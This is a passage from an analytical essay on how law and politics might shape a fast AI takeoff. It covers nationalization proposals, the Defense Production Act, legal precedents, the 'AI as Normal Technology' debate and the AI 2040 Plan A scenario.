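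Under their energy proposal, the government could choose a site, exempt it from regulations and let companies install perhaps 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines. They would use Title III of the Defense Production Act to exempt AI data centres that met security requirements from the National Environmental Policy Act, and would exclude early work such as soil sampling from review. They also want limits on lawsuits against designated projects, and faster court decisions.

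The legal basis for some of this is uncertain. Title III mainly provides money, and Harris and Harris themselves report a White House official's warning that NEPA exceptions in executive orders can be legally challenging. A waiver would also remove only the permitting bottlenecks, while their estimate that a large gas plant could take just over two years instead of five to seven assumes that supply-chain bottlenecks disappear too.

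To support the limits on lawsuits, Harris and Harris cite former counterintelligence and special operations staff who told them that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to tie up data centres in court, usually without the groups' knowledge. The report relies mostly on unnamed interviewees, so it is hard to judge how common such funding is. The limits would also apply to residents with genuine complaints about smoke or noise.

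They are as strict as Aschenbrenner on security. They would replace export blacklists, which Chinese firms evade by setting up new subsidiaries, with short lists of approved buyers. Private companies would run faster background checks, and an executive order would let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on the results without facing wrongful termination claims. An executive order can set terms for government contractors but can't repeal a state's employment law, so this would work best for jobs that already require a clearance.

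Harris and Harris discuss who would control the finished system at greater length than Aschenbrenner does. They draw on the rules for launching nuclear weapons, asking how many people should have to approve a major decision and how to check that none of them is acting under duress. They would have the Department of Energy supervise the project, but private laboratories would still do the research, because most of the officials and specialists they interviewed thought the government would manage the daily work badly.

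They are also less confident than Aschenbrenner that Congress would pay for everything. They doubt it would do so unless AI had already shown abilities like those of a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project. Private investors would therefore continue to fund the technology in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight.

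The research group Convergence Analysis thinks the whole idea of a single project is misleading. In *Soft Nationalization*, it expects the government to increase its control gradually, using whichever measures the latest security scare seems to require. By soft nationalization it means that the state gains control over AI companies, perhaps buying shares in some of them, without having to take full ownership. The group lists thirteen sets of measures, each running from mild to severe, and gives precedents for many of them:

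| Area of control | Mild version | Severe version | Precedents named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on key data | Permanent government staff inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Management | Advisers | Government-approved executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Licences or a ban | Drug approval; the moratorium on some virus research |
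| Research staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment | Travel limits in the Manhattan Project |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A full buyout | General Motors, 2009; Conrail, 1976 |

Convergence Analysis sketches three scenarios. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away top researchers, and Washington restricts where key staff may work and travel. In the second, set in 2029, Washington responds to a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons by putting government representatives on company boards. The government buys a company outright only in the last scenario, set in 2035, when it acquires a small biotechnology firm whose AI can design targeted viruses.

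The group argues that total nationalization is unlikely because Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth over $1 trillion and have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses. A takeover would hurt shareholders, provoke lawsuits and possibly end the country's technical lead. The government could get most of what it wanted by less drastic means.

This is a good argument against a takeover, but Aschenbrenner doesn't expect an outright takeover either. The real difference between him and Convergence is over whether the laboratories will merge. The term "soft nationalization" is also so broad that, if every inspection counts, a prediction of it is almost bound to come true. A reader objected in the comments that ordinary contracts and inspections hardly deserve the name, and Convergence conceded this for many of the individual measures.

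### What the Defense Production Act permits

In all these accounts, the government needs a legal power that works quickly, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the usual candidate. Suppose the Pentagon wanted a cloud company to run a secret training project on 100,000 chips. Under Title I, the government could give its order a priority rating, which would require the company to accept the order and fill it before other customers' orders, at its normal prices. If this made the company break another contract, the act would protect it from claims for damages. That protection would cover some of the customer lawsuits that might otherwise follow the forced transfers of computing power in *AI 2027*, but not lawsuits from shareholders.

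Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president can't use it to make a researcher join the project. The regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, so it is disputable whether the government could demand an entirely new kind of model. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The near-monopoly on computing power imagined in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would probably require that finding.

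Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government expand production with grants, loans and promises to buy. Title VII lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims over actions taken under an approved agreement. Rival laboratories could use such an agreement to share security methods or coordinate their work, so Title VII is a plausible legal route to something like Aschenbrenner's joint venture. A permanent merger would still have to satisfy ordinary antitrust law.

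The DPA no longer allows the president to requisition property. As the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense explains, Congress renewed only three of the act's seven original parts in 1953. The power to requisition lapsed, along with powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and consumer credit. A president can therefore use the DPA to give the government priority access to a company's computers, but not to seize the company.

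Even the remaining powers are temporary. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on voluntary agreements among the few that never expire. The government could therefore still use voluntary agreements even if Congress let the compulsory powers expire.

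In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) would expire on 30 September and described a bill to extend it by five years. The administration was still using the act in October, when it announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later, the president declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Those actions suggest that the act's main powers remained in force, but they don't show how long those powers will last. A takeoff scenario that relies on the DPA in 2027 or 2028 therefore depends on Congress keeping it in force.

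The definition of national defence is a much weaker limit. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition so far that the act is now a general tool for intervening in the economy. If refineries qualify under that definition, AI data centres almost certainly would too.

### The steel seizure case

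The main precedent against an outright takeover is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He didn't use the DPA's requisition power, which still existed, because the government considered its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize the mills without Congress. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

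A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would face the same objection. Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, which could exceed $1 trillion for the largest companies.

The case also bears on the claim in *AI 2027* that courts would be too slow to matter. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court did so within eight, which would be quick enough to interrupt even a fast takeoff. The remedy might work less well for an AI laboratory than for the steel mills, which Truman could hand back, because a court could not make officials forget an algorithm they learned during eight weeks in the laboratory.

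### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Aschenbrenner's title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The project is a better precedent for defence contracting than for nationalization. The government owned the new factories and hired private companies to build and run them. DuPont, which had no existing bomb business for the state to take over, built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

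The Manhattan Project's legal powers came largely from wartime statutes. The First War Powers Act of 1941 let agencies sign contracts without following the usual rules. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 widened the government's power to take land and to put military orders first. Within days of his appointment, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, obtained the right to use the highest priority rating.

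The Manhattan Project acquired land easily. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the army took about 59,000 acres and removed around 3,000 people, some with only a few weeks' notice. The government filed a declaration in court and deposited its estimate of the price, and ownership passed at once. Landowners could dispute the price afterwards, and some at Hanford won more money, but they didn't get their farms back. The federal government can still take land this way in peacetime if Congress has authorised the purpose, so a site for a national AI project would probably be among the easier things to secure.

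The Manhattan Project operated in secret, without outside review. NEPA did not exist until 1970, and there was no nuclear regulator. The project's own doctors set its radiation limits, and people living downwind didn't know there was anything to ask about. The army hid the spending in its budget for years, and a handful of congressional leaders learned the project's purpose only in 1944. Hanford delivered plutonium on time, but the government is still cleaning up the waste. Outside reviewers might also have missed some of that damage, but they had no chance to look for it.

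Scientists kept some of the most important secrets without a statute or a government order. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist made a faulty measurement, and his country's programme turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this error doomed the German bomb. He may be giving it too much weight, since Germany never committed resources on the American scale.

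The government could not keep a national AI project secret in the same way. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that rivals would notice its electricity use. AI is also a commercial product with more than a billion users. The government could classify the newest models and leave older ones on sale, as Boeing sells airliners to anyone and stealth aircraft only to the state. But the same researchers, chips and data centres often serve both the newest and the older models. Each time the project took more of them, customers would notice, and many would have contracts and the lawyers to enforce them.

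Aschenbrenner notes that spending on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. American technology companies were set to spend about five times that share on computing power in 2026, without a government project. The state might therefore contribute most by combining the computing power that already exists. Epoch AI's *How Big Could an AI Manhattan Project Get?* estimates that putting the country's computing power under one organisation would by itself bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. It also warns that a war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to prompt such a project, could make growth on this scale less likely.

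### Does the scenario help create the emergency?

Critics of these scenarios worry that predicting a race makes one more likely. If American officials believe that a national project is inevitable, they have a reason to start early, and China then has a reason to respond. There is some evidence that the scenarios have had influence. Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea of a national project into the mainstream. A few months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Middle East Institute cited that recommendation in its advice on the government's AI Action Plan. Rivalry with China is the commission's whole subject, though, so it might have recommended the program without the essay.

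Aschenbrenner replies that if a project is coming anyway, an early and orderly one is better than a panic. Harris and Harris argue that China is already racing, citing a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI (about $137 billion at market exchange rates). But they concede that an American project would invite China to speed up and attempt sabotage. That concession supports the critics, because if it is right, the project would intensify the rivalry that is supposed to justify it.

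The law makes this problem worse. Several of the powers in these accounts depend on the president finding that something is essential to national defence, which doesn't require a war or attack. A persuasive scenario can supply the argument for such a finding. Congress and the courts could still question the finding, but they usually defer to presidents on national security.

Another objection is that the dates are too early. Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. This criticism was reasonable in 2024, but the technical forecast has since held up rather well, and several of the *AI 2027* forecasters now also expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

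Aschenbrenner's political forecast has been less accurate. Dubach found in May 2026 that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had not used the DPA for a national project. It had loosened export controls, although Aschenbrenner had expected fear of China to make the state more protective of its lead. His deadline is 2028, so he could still be right about the national project.

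Meanwhile, the government has put pressure on individual companies. In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's AI brought the question of state control to a wider public, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* So far this looks more like the gradual pressure that Convergence Analysis described than the sudden mobilisation of 2020.

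## AI as Normal Technology: law and institutions keep adoption slow

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both present building superintelligence as the hard part of a takeoff, after which a few more years are enough to transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the delay comes after the invention. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives law as only one of several reasons for that delay.

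### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor place two stages, innovation and adoption, between the invention of an AI method and its diffusion. Innovation turns the method into a product, and adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use it. Diffusion then requires firms, professions and laws to adjust. For an AI that reads X-rays, this might mean that hospitals reorganise their radiology departments, insurers decide what to pay for a machine's reading, and a legislature decides who is liable for a missed tumour.

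Developers also learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it. When mistakes do little harm, they can release a rough version to millions of people and fix it the following week. But they have to start small and check the results before each expansion if a mistake could kill a patient. Regulators often enforce this caution, but a careful hospital would want it anyway.

The argument therefore allows for fast progress in the laboratory. Most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, and faster invention doesn't shorten the stages that follow. If a medical AI took two years to invent and eighteen to spread, inventing it overnight would save only a tenth of the total. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. By this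 reasoning, neither a sudden breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

The calculation holds only if faster invention does not shorten the other eighteen years. An AI that could also design the product, train the staff and prepare the regulatory application would shorten them too. Much of the dispute with the fast-takeoff authors is about how much AI could shorten those years.

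### The evidence for slow adoption

Some of the evidence comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do. Courts use such predictions to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and child welfare agencies use them to look for likely abuse. Most of these systems apply regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a small set of hand-picked facts. Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

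"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of such a failure in a tool from Epic, which supplies medical records software to hospitals. The tool predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

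This is a poor example of law holding AI back. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool without FDA review before University of Michigan researchers published the two-thirds figure in 2021. It is better evidence that medical AI needs testing in real hospitals, and that hospitals sometimes adopt it before the results are in.

Electricity is the main historical example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, according to the economic historian Paul David. Factory owners who only replaced steam power with electricity gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't blame any of this delay on regulation.

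Self-driving cars are closer to modern AI. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not expand each round of testing far beyond the last without endangering people.

A rough calculation shows how tight this limit is. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 10,000 would take six months, but the company would have to put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can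 show sooner that its cars injure fewer people. But it would still need some evidence of this kind, however good the software became.

Adoption figures for generative AI are harder to interpret. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used it, but most did so infrequently, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. When the researchers repeated the survey a year later, about 55% of adults used it and it took up 5.7% of working hours, which is quick growth from a low base. The personal computer had reached only 20% of adults three years after its mass-market launch, though a computer cost much more than a chatbot.

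The broader economy still looked ordinary in spring 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal and accepted the argument that its effects on jobs were slow. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in the newsletter *How to Think About Technology*, described generative AI adoption as so normal that it was boring.

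### How much of the delay would remain without the law

Narayanan and Kapoor name several obstacles to adoption that would remain even if legal requirements were waived. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that staff learned it on the job and nobody has written it down. A developer may have to rediscover that knowledge in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Firms also have to reorganise their work. Finally, a system that usually succeeds may still fail too often for tasks where errors have serious consequences, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap.

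The examples in "AI as Normal Technology" suggest that waiving the law would often have saved little time. Doing so would not have made factory owners redesign their buildings or made Epic's tool work. Even with driverless cars, the paper says, regulation played a "small but helpful role". American regulators took a light approach and kept the power to withdraw a company's licence.

The time saved by waiving an approval requirement also depends on whether the delays run one after another. A hospital might need two years to get approval for an AI and three to retrain its staff. If it starts training only after approval, a waiver cuts the wait from five years to three. If it does both at once, the wait is three years with or without the waiver.

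Once a technology works, the law can become the main obstacle to its adoption. By February 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. New York State still required a human driver, and that month Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City.

Federal rules are a narrower obstacle. They were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, and a manufacturer can normally get exemptions for only 2,500 noncompliant cars a year. Waymo could expand despite this limit because its cars kept those controls. The limit matters more to companies that want to remove them. In 2025 federal regulators simplified the exemption process and announced plans to revise the standards for driverless cars.

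Legal services are a useful comparison because a chatbot can give advice immediately, without a factory or a test track. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three bottlenecks. First, rules against practising law without a licence, and restrictions on which kinds of business may offer legal services, can keep AI away from the people who need help. Second, opposing sides in a lawsuit may both use AI to produce more documents without either getting a better result. Third, people such as judges still have to read the documents and make decisions.

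A waiver would remove the licensing rules, but not the opposing lawyers or the judge. The judge is also partly a legal bottleneck, since the law gives human judges the power to decide cases. Changing that law would be a much bigger step than letting a chatbot help someone fight an eviction.

Law can also speed adoption. A 2000 US statute made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Merely not enforcing the old rules would not have given drone companies the same certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar opportunities for law to help the adoption of AI, where it is often unclear who is liable when a system causes harm.

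### Why they doubt that countries will race to lower safety standards

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes compete by neglecting safety. It happened in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and aviation. The companies saved money while their workers or customers were harmed, and this competition ended once regulation made the companies bear the cost. Inspections, standards, liability and labelling can all do this.

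Steamboat boilers killed passengers for decades before Congress set up an effective inspection service in 1852, and regulators would not have that long in a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might spread too quickly for regulators to step in, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in high-stakes uses.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents driverless cars as a case where safety and commercial success went together. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Uber's self-driving unit was known for its lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. General Motors' Cruise expanded aggressively until October 2023, when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 and absorbed the rest of Cruise the following year.

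Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety failures helped cause the commercial ones. This is very plausible for Cruise, which could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California after it lost its permits. The wider pattern is based on only a handful of companies, and Waymo also had an exceptionally rich owner. Tesla has often been accused of using its customers as test drivers, but it was still in business and facing lawsuits when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

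"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that social media went differently from transport. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out what a car did in a crash, but it is much harder to show that an algorithm caused a teenager's depression. The paper therefore argues that races are specific to each industry and that each industry needs its own rules. Some uses of AI will probably resemble social media more than transport.

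"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a government has no obvious reason to match a rival's low safety standards, because its own citizens would be the main victims if it let unsafe AI into its hospitals. The paper compares civilian AI to nuclear power, which saw no race like the one to build nuclear weapons. It also points out that about 700 AI bills came before American state legislatures in 2024, and that talk of racing China was mostly about developing models, with no matching rush to use them carelessly.

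This argument is convincing for medical devices but weaker for the robot factories in *AI 2027*. A country that relaxed its factory rules would have more accidents, but it would also build more robots and gain economic and military power over its rivals. Many governments would accept a lot of industrial accidents to avoid falling behind a rival whose robot economy doubled every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. They also concede that, in a conflict between great powers, policymakers might accept reduced safety at home so that their AI industry could win globally, though they saw no sign of this in April 2025. These exceptions cover most of what fast-takeoff writers worry about, and civilian and military AI are hard to separate when the same factories can make household robots and weapons.

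### The critics

Some critics accept much of the essay's account of diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions adapt slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users when the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted.

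The main example is medicine. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software and train its staff. A doctor can now ask ChatGPT about a patient without any of that. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

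In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool is not the same as using it for something important. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

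The gap between 76% and 12% is so wide that the two surveys probably measured different things. In either case, the doctors did not need a waiver, because the law lets a doctor take advice from almost anywhere, provided the doctor makes the decision and answers for it. Legal barriers therefore slow the spread of AI advice only a little, and much less than they slow the transfer of authority to AI.

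A rule requiring a doctor's signature still protects the patient if the doctor reads the AI's advice and sometimes rejects it, but if the doctor signs everything the AI suggests, the AI is in effect treating the patient even though the rule is still in force. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person has to approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality, or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns.

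The AI Futures Project also denies that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show that such development must always be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the group thinks the cars took so long because their software learned inefficiently from data, a problem later AI could overcome. The same reply applies to tacit knowledge, since a good new employee learns much of it within a year.

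This is a strong reply about learning, but it doesn't address proof of safety. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because society has a century of experience with people who pass it. Regulators have no comparable record for a new kind of AI, so even if a system learned to drive in an afternoon, they would still need evidence of how often it crashed.

The two sides also focus on different users. AI Futures Project thinks the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The companies face few rules on how they use AI internally, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude the military from their analysis. AI Futures Project admits that industry presents more obstacles, especially where it needs robots and converted factories, but expects a superintelligence to help by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

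Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, officials may grant waivers that serve their own interests, such as an exemption for a factory that brings jobs.

### The joint statement

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft after participants at a July workshop failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen took part for *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor for *AI as Normal Technology*.

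They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, industries would hand tasks over to AI gradually as they came to trust it and built new ways of working. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

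This leaves a disagreement about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in the real world. If so, a law that restricts AI in hospitals or on roads also slows AI progress, because developers lose the experience they would have gained there. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will get most of the way to strong AGI inside their own data centres, where such laws have little effect. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, treats this as the main difference between the two accounts.

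The joint statement's signatories want governments to require developers to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to examine AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more government employees who understand the technology. They oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. They consider AI diffusion generally good, but don't want to push AI into everything as fast as possible.

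Most of these rules would apply to AI developers. The statement does not cover whether governments should keep or waive drug approvals, professional licences or building permits, the legal question on which the two scenarios differ most. Audits were probably much easier to agree on.

The forecasts behind the statement have also changed. Everyone who signed it thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A year later, *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On that schedule, the period in which both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology could be nearly over.

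### How the argument changed in 2026

Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not about danger, and thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify the government in stopping companies from selling certain models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about diffusion had never covered misuse. Legal barriers can delay AI's benefits more than its misuse, because a hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it can rely on AI, and a criminal doesn't.

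"AI as Normal Technology" favours strengthening society's defences, such as by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But it acknowledges that this requires Congress and many agencies to work together, and that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the American government. In its view, this weakness makes it more tempting for the president to act alone, including through the Defense Production Act. The slow institutions that hold AI back in this account may therefore also give a president a reason to bypass them.

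Their position on self-improving AI has shifted as well. In the 2025 essay, they said the diffusion argument applied however fast AI methods improved. In a footnote to their guide that September, they conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively. In his July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, perhaps through such self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

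These statements are hard to reconcile. If the outside limits hold however good AI becomes, self-improvement should make little difference to them. Narayanan and Kapoor may expect the limits to hold but be less sure about AI far beyond today's. That view is reasonable, but it is weaker than the original essay's claim and less reassuring now that forecasters see AI speeding up AI research.

On 10 November 2026, the day those forecasters shortened their timelines, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, they report, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars,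 which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, for regulatory and safety reasons. They ask whether testing could become faster, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Their forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on whether governments act on such suggestions.

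## Scenarios that treat the strength of law as a political choice

Narayanan and Kapoor expect law to keep slowing AI roughly as it does now. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that governments can choose how strict the law will be. In theScenario, the United States and China agree on far stricter rules in 2029, which delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, and its authors individually put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*.

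### The agreement

Law achieves little in the first two years of the story. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that barely changes the situation, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes an international deal, which China accepts.

The first rules apply to chips, because software is easy to copy and advanced chips come from only a few factories. Any company that has bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips has to declare them. Within a year, regulators account for every holding above about 2,800. About 1% of the chips sold remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or the chips are out of use. Analysts find half of these with satellite images, and both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.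 Although the amnesty is a waiver, it brings more chips under the new law.

Both countries then put their chips in licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's machines. New training stops while they set this up, though companies may keep running existing models. From 2030, companies can train again for profit, below a ceiling on capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, as Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, and cautiously start again in 2040. Most other countries join. Each regulates its own companies, and there is no single global regulator, according to the summary that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published with a podcast interview of Kokotajlo.

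Under Plan A, a company could train a more capable model only in a licensed data centre, and only if the ceiling were high enough to allow it. The main legal barrier would therefore apply inside the data centre, where law has the least effect in *AI 2027*.

The story moves from the proposal to an organisation that includes most of the world within 2029. Real agreements of this kind have taken much longer to become American law. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, in January 1993. The Senate approved it in April 1997, and in October 1998 Congress passed the law governing inspections of American sites. Plan A would almost certainly need Congress too, since a president has no general power to make companies move their chips into licensed buildings and admit Chinese auditors. A frightened Congress can act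 in weeks, as it did over Covid, but it would then have little time to write good rules.

### Zones that hold growth back

Governments in *AI 2027* create special economic zones to get rid of red tape. Plan A instead uses such zones to restrict AI-driven industry, which may operate only inside them. All parties monitor the zones, and the countries let robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold each year.

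*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's figures for 2032. The American cap is 80 million robots, and companies' demand for more pushes the price of a permit for one robot to about $200,000.

Alexander gives two reasons for the limits. The first is rivalry. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. The second is misuse, because the technology that cures cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon. He adds that the zones would keep a 200-storey factory out of people's backyards, much as planning law does now.

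A robot permit limits how many robots a company may run, but it doesn't establish that they are safe for the people working beside them or that the factory's waste is harmless. A zone would still need separate product, labour and environmental rules, and a government could combine a strict cap on robots with lax pollution rules. The law outside the zones would still have to cover whatever they shipped out, including medicines.

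The largest change for workers in the story is a "citizen's dividend", funded mostly by permit fees for robots and computing power. It pays every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. People would depend much less on employment law for their income and much more on the rules that set permit prices.

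The permit figures are roughly consistent with the first dividend. If the cap quadrupled to 80 million in a year, companies would need 60 million new permits, at a cost of $12 trillion. Divided among about 270 million adults, that is around $44,000 each, not counting permits for computing power.

Those payments would give the cap unusually strong political support, because a politician who waived the fees would cut almost every voter's income. But companies would have a strong reason to fight it, since an exemption for one factory with 100,000 robots would be worth $20 billion. Larsen expects tens of trillions of dollars of industry pressure against regulation during this period, along with immense public pressure for it.

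The robot cap also has a basic design problem. Regulators can compare chips by calculations per second, but they have no similar measure for robots, which range from warehouse arms to humanoids. Larsen lists this among the details he and his colleagues had not worked out. The LessWrong reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while Washington would object to a limit based on the numbers each country already has. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and returning to them a year or two later.

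Even with all these limits, American output in the story grows by about 50% in 2032 and a little over 80% a year from 2033. The reviewer thinks 30–60% is more likely, even though real restrictions would probably be weaker than those in the plan. Either rate is far above the usual US rate of about 3%. If the forecast is even roughly right, strict law and rapid growth conflict less than the pressure for waivers in *AI 2027* suggests.

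### Whether an agreement can remove race pressure

Plan A assumes that race pressure comes mainly from each country's inability to check what the other is doing. If inspectors can confirm that both have slowed, the usual argument for relaxing the rules becomes much weaker.

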